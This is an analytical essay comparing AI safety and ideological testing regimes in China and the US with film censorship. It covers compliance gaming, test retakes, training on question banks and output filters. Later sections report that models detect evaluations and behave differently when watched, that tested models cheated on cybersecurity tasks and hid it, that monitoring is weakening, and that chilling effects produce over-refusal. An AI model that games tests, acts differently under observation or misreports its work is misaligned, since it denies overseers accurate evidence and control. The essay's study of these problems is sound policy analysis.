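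China's government keeps the final decision on releasing a chatbot, but it let companies help write the test and leaves much of the testing to them. The national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 41 drafting organizations, 23 of them companies. The companies include the AI developers DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, as well as NetEase, which sells compliance services. The other organizations are universities and state bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry.

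The list does not show who wrote which clause, so it is not evidence by itself that the companies softened the rules. They may not have got the rules they wanted on training data. According to Bit Wise, Alibaba asked regulators in an April 2024 article not to control what goes into a model too tightly and to put more of the restrictions on what comes out. Yet the final standard goes into much more detail than the 2024 draft about not training on personal information or copyrighted works without permission. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable those provisions are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

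Developers may hire an outside agency to run the standard's tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that essentially nobody had done so. The State Administration for Market Regulation bars the person who labels a set of training examples from also reviewing it, but the labeler and the reviewer both work for the company that wants to pass.

The government's own tests are therefore the main check on false reporting. Officials can check a company's claim that its model gives acceptable answers by questioning the model. It is much harder to discover what was in billions of pages of training text, and an anonymous Beijing tech worker cited by Bit Wise argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it.

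The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, runs separate evaluations that lead to certificates. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register, CAICT tests their systems in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicizes the results. The tests cover the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms, among other things. CAICT works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part.

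These tests find problems. In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". However, most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, as ChinAI points out, so a developer can learn that its model is dangerous without its customers finding out. This probably makes companies more willing to register but gives them less reason to fix the model.

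Chinese rules require less outside testing for the most advanced dangers. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor listed among the standard's main drafters, said in an interview cited by ChinAI that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She said they depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

### A standards body for American AI

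In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a body to test the most advanced AI models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

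Under the proposal, the body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier-class". Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

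The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other dangerous capabilities. They would also check for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards, so part of the review would concern a model's conduct. Hassabis did not propose testing a model's politics. At first the body would consult the companies on its tests, but eventually it would write its own and keep them secret from the companies, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

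Competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised the idea, according to 杨宸 in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to restrict another, and technology executives had complained that its actions were inconsistent and opaque. A known procedure with a 30-day limit would be an improvement for them, much as studios found it easier to deal with Breen's office than with censors who disagreed with each other.

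The administration considered a similar plan for an industry-funded regulator answerable to the SEC. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

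The three companies decided to go ahead without federal oversight. They hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The authority would set standards for testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. In September its enforcement powers were still undefined. 李 reported that the founders had not settled whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing center.

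Zuckerberg and Huang signed the September accord, in which six developers promised the White House that they would monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that a committee of each company's board will read the auditors' reports and that the accord leaves open making these steps law later. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." Hollywood's producers policed each other between 1930 and 1934, and that arrangement led to the release of *Queen Christina*.

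### Competence and capture

The best argument for industry review is that the government may not be able to do the job alone. In *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute, said that when the United States set up its drug regulator, scientists more or less knew how to run a reliable trial. Modern randomized drug trials came later, but regulators had decades to develop them. An AI body would have to invent its measurements while using them, on models that keep changing. It would also have to compete with developers for staff and pay for a lot of computing.

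The danger is capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the industry it reviews. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry ones, but the public representatives' interests can also drift toward the industry's. The article recommends using only neutral funding to write the standards, while having AI companies help pay for shared testing tools.

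Independent funding would help, but film history suggests that funding is only part of the problem. The studios paid for the Production Code Administration in both its lax and strict periods. Between those periods, the studios faced threats of a boycott and federal legislation, their association stopped letting rival producers decide appeals, and films needed the seal to reach the best cinemas. British distributors pay the BBFC, yet it refused *Manhunt 2* twice, and an appeals body overruled it. An industry-funded reviewer can still be strict if leniency would harm the industry more than strictness.

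This gives some reason for optimism about AI. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh laws for all of them, so the others have a reason to want it tested. But while Hollywood's audience could see an indecent scene and complain, AI customers usually cannot see that a model has learned to deceive its testers, and a company under pressure from competitors might risk releasing such a model. Industry reviewers are therefore likely to be stricter about visible embarrassments, such as a chatbot insulting a religion, than about hidden faults that are expensive to fix.

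Another weakness is that companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, now decide which models outside evaluators may examine, usually under a nondisclosure agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome result might not be given access to the next model. Breen did not have this problem, because a studio that withheld a film from him would have had trouble showing it.

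A third concern is that the largest companies will write rules that suit themselves. 李 reported that some industry figures fear the new standards authority will keep open-model developers out, although Meta and many of those developers would probably not face its first reviews. Even if nobody required a certificate, a small company could lose sales because it didn't have one. Fortune (2026) described a worry among makers of open models that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones. Hassabis would let any developer qualify and would give open-source representatives seats on the board, which would reduce this danger if they had real votes.

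### Who will end up doing the testing

Film and broadcast review suggests that developers, and organizations they fund, will do most of the testing of models' values, using standards they helped write. Officials will repeat some of the tests. Testers will be reasonably honest where outsiders can repeat their tests, someone other than the developers' rivals hears appeals, and a model that fails loses access to customers. Without those conditions, companies will tend to excuse one another, particularly when the failing model belongs to an important member.

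Much of this prediction already holds in China. Developers test their own models, officials test them again, and an unfiled chatbot can be taken off the market. The American purchasing rules fit partly, since contractors run their own bias tests and agencies can stop paying, but no office is clearly responsible for repeating those tests. The American release reviews do not fit, because government experts run the tests themselves. However, these reviews mainly test hacking ability, a subject on which the security agencies have their own expertise and secret information.

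The planned standards authority would be a good test of the prediction. If it has no legal power and its members' rivals decide the appeals, but it still makes a founding company hold back a major model for failing a conduct test, that would count strongly against the prediction. It would also count strongly against the prediction if a government hired enough testers to examine every major model's values without relying on the developers' results.

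## Passing the test without meeting its purpose

A developer that tests its own model is tempted to aim for the score itself. Compliance gaming means satisfying a test's literal requirements without achieving its purpose. Writers, studios and cinemas did this under film review. AI companies can use some of the same tricks and several new ones. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

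### How films got past the reviewers

One trick was to give the reviewers something to cut. Mae West, who wrote much of her own material for films such as *I'm No Angel* (1933), said late in life that she had put in scenes too crude to use, and that the censors removed those and left the lines she wanted. She may have embellished the story over the years. The Production Code office's letters record which lines its reviewers disliked, but not which of those West wanted cut.

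Planting scenes for a reviewer to cut works only if the reviewer bargains and is satisfied with a few cuts. It would be useless against a numerical pass mark like China's, because each planted bad answer would lower the score.

Studios also added moral endings. In *Baby Face* (1933), Barbara Stanwyck plays Lily, who sleeps her way up through a New York bank after an elderly cobbler who reads Nietzsche tells her to use men to get what she wants. When New York's examiners rejected the film, Warner Bros. changed the cobbler's speech so that he warned her about choosing the wrong way. The studio also added a closing scene in which the bank's directors report that Lily and her husband have given up their money and moved to a steel town. The new ending is very short, and Lily's rise still fills most of the film. The film historian Richard Maltby discussed the revisions in a 1986 article in the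 journal *Screen*. The Library of Congress found a copy of the earlier version in 2004, so anyone can now compare the two.

A developer could similarly train a chatbot to end a doubtful answer with an approved sentence. A grader who looked mainly for that sentence would pass the answer, but a reader might remember the rest of it better.

Innuendo was subtler because reviewers sometimes helped write it. In *Casablanca* (1942), Ilsa, a married woman, visits her former lover Rick at night. The Code office thought the script implied that they slept together. It suggested replacing a fade-out with a dissolve, which implies a shorter gap in time, and keeping any bed or couch out of the next scene. In the finished film they embrace, the picture dissolves to an airport tower for about three and a half seconds, and then Rick is standing and smoking. In a 1996 essay about those few seconds, Maltby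 argued that the film supports both an innocent and a sexual reading.

The scene served the office's purpose if the office wanted to keep children from noticing an affair, but defeated that purpose if the office wanted to keep adultery out of films.

In other cases the reviewers probably missed the meaning. The Code office told Warner Bros. that Joel Cairo, a character in *The Maltese Falcon* (1941), must not come across as gay. But the film kept the word "gunsel", which Humphrey Bogart's detective uses for a young gunman. The word had meant a boy kept by an older man, though it sounds like slang for a man with a gun. A keyword list has the same weakness, since it can catch only words whose meaning its writers know.

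Finally, the public could see a different film from the one the reviewers had approved. For her book *Cut-Pieces* (2014), the anthropologist Lotte Hoek followed the making and showing of a Bangladeshi action film that she calls *Mintu the Murderer*. Cut-pieces are short strips of pornographic film. Filmmakers shot them separately and didn't submit them to the censor board, and cinemas spliced them into the approved reels. In China, the film regulator canceled the permit for Li Yu's *Lost in Beijing* in January 2008, after its producers showed an unapproved version at the Berlin film festival and sex scenes cut from the film spread online.

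A developer can change an approved model without the physical splicing needed to alter a film print. It can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and users may notice only that the answers seem different. If the model's weights are open, people with no connection to the developer can also change it.

### Coaching for the ideological test

In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that preparing for China's test was so daunting that it had created a "cottage industry" of agencies that help AI companies pass, much as tutors prepare American students for the SAT. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) quotes the passage, but its headline mixes up two parts of the test. The content question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, while the 95 percent refusal mark applies to a separate set.

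An SAT tutor can teach algebra or teach students to eliminate wrong answers without doing any. Similarly, a coaching agency might find real faults in a client's model and show the client how to fix them, or it might supply a keyword list and drill the model on questions that officials tend to ask. The *Journal*'s short description fits either kind of work. An agency with many clients could also learn more about the secret official questions than any one client could, because it would hear the regulator's complaints about each client's model.

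Local government has also paid for tutoring. In October 2025 Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, invited bids for a contract worth up to 1.25 million yuan, or about $175,000. Xuhui District's *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025) sets out what the winning bidder had to provide by the end of August 2026:

- at least 40 tutoring sessions for companies going through filing, the full approval procedure
- at least 20 sessions for companies using the lighter registration
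- at least 15 safety tests of local companies' algorithms, with advice on fixing any problems
- at least four training sessions, two on the rules for generative AI and two on labeling AI-generated content

The district said it wanted every company that ought to file to do so. Bidders could earn points for staff who had coached companies through filing before, so the district evidently expected a market of experienced coaches.

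Paying for this help is not in itself gaming the test. A small company may fail because it misunderstood a form or forgot to test for age discrimination, and a tutor can fix that. Breen's office coached Hollywood similarly when it told studios which lines to rewrite, and the resulting films contained less of what the Code prohibited.

The district wanted the same contractor to tutor companies and test their algorithms, which gives the contractor a reason to find that the companies it tutored have improved. The contract's targets count sessions and tests, so the contractor could meet them all without making any model behave better or getting a single company through filing.

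### Where Chinese services block answers

A company can also leave its model largely unchanged and put a filter around it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a 2026 security conference paper, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues worked out where five popular Chinese chatbots apply such filters.

The researchers and three experts on Chinese information controls wrote 80 sensitive questions, such as "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" They put each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. Between March 9 and 16, 2025, a program typed every question into each service five times, each in a new chat. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between the service and their browser, so they could compare what the company's server sent with what an ordinary user would have seen on the screen.

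The comparison revealed filters at three stages. Some services rejected a question before the model began to answer, and some stopped during or after a web search. All five could also cut off an answer while the model was writing it. Because a model sends its answer in small pieces, a user might see several sentences before a warning replaced them.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share | Most common stage |
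|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78% | Answer |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% | Answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% | Answer |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% | Question |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% | Question |

Filters on questions were very consistent. Qwen's filter caught the same 33 questions in all five tests. Filters on answers were erratic, blocking an answer at least once for 349 combinations of question, service and language, but in all five tests for only 29 of them. This is probably because a model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain whatever sets off the filter.

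In one test, the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was. The model named Xi Jinping and described his position accurately and without criticism. The server sent the whole answer to the browser, but the user saw only a warning that the text might contain inappropriate content.

These counts cover only visible blocking. If a developer had trained its model to decline politely or repeat the official account, the researchers would have recorded an unblocked answer. Doubao's 6 percent therefore doesn't show that its answers were more candid than Baidu-Chat's. The tests also took place about eight months before the current national standard took effect, and all five services have changed since.

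### Certifying a service whose filters sit outside the model

When New York's examiners ordered a cut, the distributor removed the scene from the print, so the audience could not see it. But a chatbot's filter only hides an answer that the model still produces. An official who approves the chatbot is approving the model, filter and keyword list together, and these can be separated.

An open-weight model can pass the government's test and still not meet the test's purpose once someone downloads it. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship vanished. Some of it remained, so the developers had trained part of the censorship into the models and added the rest afterward. A Chinese approval number is therefore poor evidence of what a downloaded copy will output.

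Whether a filter counts as gaming the test depends on what the state wants. If it wants to control what the public reads, a reliable filter achieves that as well as training does, and a company can update the filter within hours of a scandal. If it wants a model with particular values, a filter can conceal that the model doesn't have them.

China's test partly addresses this problem, because its main pass mark applies to answers before any filtering. A model that passes can still give many answers that its developer would filter, so the filters that Ablove and colleagues found are not evidence that the models would have failed.

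Filters are much less useful for passing a test of conduct. A program can recognize a banned phrase, but it would have more trouble recognizing that a model had falsely claimed to have checked a set of accounts, because the false sentence looks like a true one. A certificate for honesty would therefore have to depend mostly on how the model itself behaves. A certificate for viewpoints could reasonably cover a filtered service if it listed the scores with and without the filter and identified the versions of the model and the filter.

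### Taking the test again

When Alfred Hitchcock submitted *Psycho* in 1960, the Code office's reviewers disagreed about whether the shower scene showed nudity. According to Stephen Rebello's *Alfred Hitchcock and the Making of Psycho* (1990), Hitchcock sent the footage back unchanged. The reviewers who had seen nudity the first time no longer saw it, while some of the others now did. The story rests on the memories of people who worked on the film, but it illustrates why resubmitting can be worthwhile even if nothing has changed.

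Suppose an examiner asks a model 500 forbidden questions, drawn at random, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them, or 475, to pass. A model that refuses only 93 percent of such questions in general use should fail. On average it will refuse 465 of the 500, ten too few. But the number typically varies by five or six from one set of questions to another, and the model has about a 4 percent chance of getting a set easy enough to pass on a single attempt.

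If the company can try ten times with a fresh set of questions each time, the chance of failing every attempt is 0.957 to the tenth power, or about 0.64. The model therefore has about a 36 percent chance of passing at least once, even though nobody has improved it.

| Model's true refusal rate | Chance of passing one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
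| 92% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 93% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 55% | More than 99% |
| 97% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

Repeated attempts mainly help models that fall slightly short. A model that refuses only 90 percent of forbidden questions would almost certainly fail all ten times. The calculation also assumes independent attempts. If the examiner reused the same 500 questions and the model answered them in nearly the same way, later attempts would add little to its chance of passing.

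The examiner can remove the advantage by adding up the results of all the attempts. Over ten attempts, the model would face 5,000 questions and need 4,750 refusals to pass, but would average 4,650. Its chance of passing by luck would be less than one in a million.

Officials can count only the attempts they know about. A Chinese company testing its own model before filing could run the test ten times and report the best result. It could also save several versions of the model during training and submit whichever happened to score highest. Retesting an improved model is reasonable, but a regulator would learn more from every round's scores than from the last round's alone.

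### Training on the question bank

Luck can raise a model's score by a few points, but training on the test questions can raise it much more. A test of 500 questions is useful only because they represent the millions that users might ask. If the developer has not prepared the model for the test questions, the model's refusal rate on them is a fair estimate of its refusal rate on similar ones.

Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of forbidden questions. Its developer obtains the test's bank of 500 questions and fine-tunes the model until it refuses all of them. The training might teach the model to refuse forbidden questions more generally, or little more than how to respond to those 500. In the second case, the test score rises from 80 to 100 percent, but the model still refuses only about 80 percent of the forbidden questions that users write.

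The developer doesn't need the entire question bank. Suppose its model answers one in five of the users' questions that it should refuse, but refuses every question it was trained on. If it was trained on three-quarters of the questions in a test, it will score 95 percent on average. That is exactly the pass mark for refusals in China's national standard, so the model would pass about half the time.

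Chinese companies write the question banks for their own tests, so they always know the questions. The required monthly updates help only if the new questions differ in substance, and a company could meet the requirement by replacing one city's name with another. The officials' secret questions are therefore a more important safeguard than anything in the standard, but coaching agencies have a commercial reason to find out what those questions are.

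A tester can detect this kind of training by writing new questions on the same subjects and comparing the scores. If a model refuses 99 percent of the old questions but only 82 percent of the new ones, its developer has probably trained it on the old ones or on something very similar. The same comparison would distinguish a good coaching agency from a bad one, because a good agency's clients would also do well on questions that neither they nor the agency had seen.

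### A model that may recognize the test

A film plays the same way for a censor as for a paying audience. A Bangladeshi cinema could leave out the spliced footage when it expected an inspector, but that was a person's decision. Engineering offers a closer comparison to AI models. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and relaxed them on the road.

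Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Its training text includes a lot of writing about AI testing, and tests often contain clues, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it.

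Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published findings on December 2, 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded that many properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96 percent of runs of one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently when someone was monitoring them.

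Chinese models have developed the same ability. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly as much as American models within a few months. Neo Research, the lab behind the finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

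The 96 percent figure is striking but easy to overinterpret. A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any differently, and it may suspect the same thing while helping a real customer. A test result becomes misleading when the model suspects a test more often during tests than in ordinary use and also behaves better when it does.

Running more trials does not help if the model recognizes all of them as tests. Suppose a model obeys an order to stop 98 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 85 percent of the time when it doesn't. An examiner who runs 500 trials that the model recognizes will measure about 98 percent, and running 50,000 will only make that estimate more precise. The examiner will not discover the 85 percent rate, which is the one that matters to the public.

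A pass then supports only the narrower claim that the model behaves acceptably when a situation looks like a test. This still has some value because it shows that the model can recognize what its examiners want, just as Volkswagen's emissions tests showed that its cars could run cleanly.

This should be a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of viewpoint. A blunt question about Tiananmen Square looks much the same whether it comes from an official or a student, and a model trained to refuse the official will usually refuse the student too. But a conduct test is often meant to show what a model does when it could get away with something. AISI's own tests suggest that this concern is fair. When the institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating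 cheated*).

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or observe models in real use. AISI describes monitoring, often by a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and reasoning, as a core way to stop harmful behavior. According to its December findings, however, models are becoming harder to monitor as well as to test.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators start before a model is finished, working inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, lists evaluation awareness as one reason why examining a finished model shortly before release is not enough. The Code office similarly read scripts months before a studio had a film to show. Early access would let evaluators see how a developer had trained its model for a test. It would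 also bring them closer to the company they were judging, which would be a serious drawback if the company could end the arrangement.

### Scores that rise faster than behavior improves

Film review suggests that once approval depends on a known test, applicants improve faster at the test than at what it measures. For AI models, official scores should settle just above the pass mark. Scores on new questions, given without warning to the service people use, should be lower. The gap should grow as a test gets older and coaches learn more about it, and it should be larger for conduct than for viewpoints.

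The evidence so far is indirect. China's coaching agencies and layers of filters show that companies work hard to pass, but companies would also work hard if passing required real improvement. Nobody outside the government can compare official scores with independent ones, because China keeps the official scores secret. The American purchasing rules don't yet produce a score that a vendor could inflate. A developer gaming the American hacking benchmark would want its model to do badly, to avoid a review.

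A regulator could check the prediction cheaply by retesting a sample of certified services each year through ordinary user accounts, using questions written that week. If the results kept matching the official scores, within the margin expected from chance, then filmmakers' tricks would have been a poor guide to how AI companies behave.

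## Self-censorship and over-refusal

Some applicants game a review to keep material that the reviewer would remove, while others give up material that the reviewer would have allowed. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people drop lawful expression in advance because they fear refusal, delay or punishment. In an AI model, this would appear mainly as over-refusal, where the model declines questions that the authority would have let it answer.

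### Why people stop short of the line

The standard account of self-censorship comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Courts make mistakes, so a writer who is confident that an article is legal could still lose in court, and defending the case would be expensive even if the writer won. Silence usually costs much less, so a rational writer leaves out some lawful material. Schauer distinguished this from ordinary deterrence, as Penney explains in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). A libel law ought to discourage libel, and it chills speech only when it also discourages lawful statements. The Supreme Court had made a similar point in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), warning that critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

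Suppose a fight scene would add $1 million to a film's earnings, but a ban in China would cost the studio $50 million. The scene is worth keeping only if it raises the chance of a ban by less than 2 percentage points.

Now suppose the studio will accept a 2 percent risk in total and expects the censors to allow ten minutes of fighting on average. If the censors' limit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one minute, the studio should stop at about eight minutes. If the standard deviation is two minutes, it should stop at about six. The censors are no stricter on average in the second case, but the audience loses another two minutes because the censors are less predictable.

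Vagueness can have the opposite effect when a wrong guess does little harm. Mae West could plant lines for the censors to cut because she lost only the lines they rejected. A Chinese developer that fails a filing test can retrain its model and try again, which is tedious but not ruinous. An answer that causes a scandal after launch could do the developer much more harm, so fear of what happens after approval may make developers more cautious than the test does.

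Penney thinks Schauer's account is too narrow. He argues that people who are unsure what is allowed often conform to what they think others will accept. They may keep talking but say what they think others expect. If he is right, a chilled chatbot might answer every question but give its users very little information.

### Measuring what nobody made

New York's count of 23 rejected films in the year to June 1938 covers only films made and submitted. A board that rejected nothing might be lenient, or it might have frightened every filmmaker into avoiding anything it would reject. The share of AI models that pass an official test has the same weakness.

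In *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013), Kendrick accepts that chilling effects probably exist but doubts that anyone can measure them precisely. Measuring them requires knowing what people would have said under a different law, which nobody can observe. Researchers have tried court records, comparisons between groups, interviews, surveys and economic models.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was monitoring internet use on a vast scale. Penney compared how people used Wikipedia before and after the news, and *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* reports clear evidence that fear of surveillance had discouraged them from looking things up. A before-and-after comparison can detect a sudden change, but it would miss caution that built up over decades.

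Surveys can cover behavior that leaves no record. After the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested the Facebook data of more than 87 million people, researchers asked over 2,200 American social media users how they had reacted. Forty-two percent said they had changed their behavior on Facebook, and 25 percent said they had censored their own posts. But people don't always remember or report their behavior accurately.

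Film historians have an advantage in studying self-censorship because studios keep drafts and letters. If a scene appears in an early script and disappears after a censor's warning, that is fairly good evidence of self-censorship. But historians can't find the stories that writers never proposed, because those left no record.

### China's film permit and Hollywood's scripts

China's film law, which took effect on March 1, 2017, gives a studio several chances to be cautious. According to China Justice Observer (2016), a company must file an outline of the screenplay before shooting. If the film involves a sensitive theme such as national security, diplomacy, religion or the military, the company must submit the full script. It then submits the finished film for a screening permit, without which nobody may show it in cinemas or online.

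On paper, this was a modest relaxation. Rules from 2001 had let the regulator examine the completed script of a film on any subject, according to *Film Industry Promotion Law*, a page in an online history of media classification. But the new law also bars films that harm "national dignity, honor or interests" or disturb social order, and it ends its list with any other content that laws or regulations prohibit. A producer who wanted to avoid delay might well treat a borderline theme as sensitive.

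Foreign studios face the same censors and have a lot of money at stake. *Avengers: Endgame* (2019) made $614 million in China. *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020), a report by PEN America, which campaigns for writers' freedom of expression, examines how Chinese censorship has changed American films. It describes a quota of 34 foreign films a year that can earn a share of Chinese ticket sales. Officials also choose a film's release date and can limit its advertising, so they can hurt even a film they have approved.

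Studios learned in 1997 that one film could damage a whole company. That year *Kundun* and *Seven Years in Tibet* dealt with China's takeover of Tibet, and *Red Corner* criticized China's courts. China barred the companies behind the three films from doing business there for five years. In 1998 Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, apologized for *Kundun* to China's premier while discussing Disney's plans to expand there.

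The censors' working methods add to the uncertainty. PEN America found that they usually raise objections by phone or in person, so studios have few written decisions to learn from. A senior official can also reverse an approval. Officials withdrew Quentin Tarantino's *Django Unchained* without a public explanation after cinemas had begun showing it. One producer told PEN America that it was hard to work out how to self-censor, because "you just don't know what is right and what is wrong".

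The best evidence that studios changed films in advance comes from emails that hackers stole from Sony in 2014. Sony removed a shot of aliens destroying part of the Great Wall from every country's version of the comedy *Pixels*. One executive explained that bloggers would otherwise compare the versions and notice the change. Sony also played down the relationship between an American corporation and the Chinese government in its 2014 remake of *RoboCop*.

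Other changes were visible to the public. The makers of *Red Dawn* (2012) filmed a Chinese invasion of the United States, then digitally changed the flags and insignia to make the invaders North Korean. In a 2019 trailer for *Top Gun: Maverick*, Tom Cruise's jacket no longer had the Taiwanese flag it had in the original film.

PEN America's evidence has several weaknesses. Most of the people it interviewed insisted on anonymity, so readers cannot judge how much they knew. It collected examples of changed films but did not count the films studios left alone, so it cannot show how common such changes are. Studios may also change films to please Chinese audiences rather than officials, and PEN America concedes these motives are hard to separate. For example, a screenwriter said *Doctor Strange* had replaced a Tibetan character partly to avoid offending China, then said this was his own justification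 and not the studio's. Some critics instead blamed the change on Hollywood's habit of giving Asian roles to white actors.

*PEN America imposes double standards of free expression in Hollywood* (Zhang, 2020), published in Chinese state media, made a different objection, accusing the group of practicing censorship itself by telling studios what to do. The comparison is weak because PEN America has no power to keep a film out of cinemas. The objection would be stronger if it cited the Pentagon, which lends military equipment and advice to films that it expects to reflect well on the armed forces. PEN America acknowledges this influence.

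These objections apply less to the Sony emails than to the interviews, because the executives were explaining their decisions to each other and did not expect anyone else to read the emails. The emails show that a major studio changed the versions of its films shown worldwide to avoid a Chinese refusal, but they don't show how often other studios did the same.

The *Top Gun* case also suggests that this kind of caution can fade. The Taiwanese flag was back on the jacket when the film opened in 2022, and it earned more than a billion dollars without a Chinese release. A studio that no longer expects to release its films in China has less reason to worry about Chinese censors.

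### When game approvals stopped

A studio can't win approval by cutting scenes if the reviewer has stopped reviewing. Game companies in China, which need a license for each game before they can charge players for it, faced this problem twice. Regulators stopped issuing licenses in March 2018, during the government reorganization that also gave the party's propaganda department control of film, and started again that December. They stopped again from late July 2021 to April 2022, while the government was tightening its limits on how long children could play.

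Approvals fell from more than 9,000 in 2017 to about 1,400 in 2020 and 512 in 2022, then recovered to more than 1,000 in 2023. The halts explain only part of the fall, because regulators also began refusing some types of simple card and board games. The state-run *Securities Daily* reported that about 14,000 game-related companies closed in the last months of 2021, compared with 18,000 in all of 2020. Many would probably have closed anyway, but the monthly rate had risen considerably.

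A halt in licensing hurts harmless games as much as offensive ones, and it affects what companies make afterward. Tencent, China's largest game company, had a very popular mobile version of the shooting game *PUBG* but no license to charge for it. In May 2019 it closed the game and moved players to *Game for Peace*, a licensed replacement with a patriotic theme, in which characters who lose a gunfight wave goodbye instead of dying.

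A similar halt would hurt an AI company more, because a model can fall behind its competitors within months. This remains a possibility, since China's regulator has kept accepting AI services throughout 2025 and 2026. But companies that remember the game halts have a reason to stay on good terms with the authorities even when their own products break no rules.

### A chill without a permit

Self-censorship does not require a permit system, as American television demonstrates. Nobody reviews programs for the government before they air, but the FCC, which licenses the stations, can fine them afterward for showing indecent material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Material is indecent, roughly, if it depicts sexual or excretory matters in a patently offensive way.

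For years the FCC tolerated an occasional swearword. In March 2004 it changed its position and ruled that the singer Bono's single expletive at an awards show the year before had been indecent. That September it proposed fines of $550,000 against CBS stations for the brief exposure of Janet Jackson's breast during the Super Bowl halftime show.

ABC planned to broadcast *Saving Private Ryan*, Steven Spielberg's film about the Normandy landings, on Veterans Day, November 11, 2004. The soldiers in the film swear often, and the network had shown it uncut on the same holiday in 2001 and 2002. This time about 65 of its roughly 225 affiliated stations refused to carry it, even though ABC offered to pay any fines. Station owners also worried about their licenses. Some had asked the FCC whether the film was safe to show, but the agency declined to rule in advance because that would have been censorship.

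In February 2005 the FCC decided that the film was not indecent, since the language was part of a realistic portrayal of war. More than a quarter of ABC's stations had therefore declined to air a lawful program. This chilling effect is unusually easy to see because ABC had shown the film before the policy changed and the FCC ruled on it afterward.

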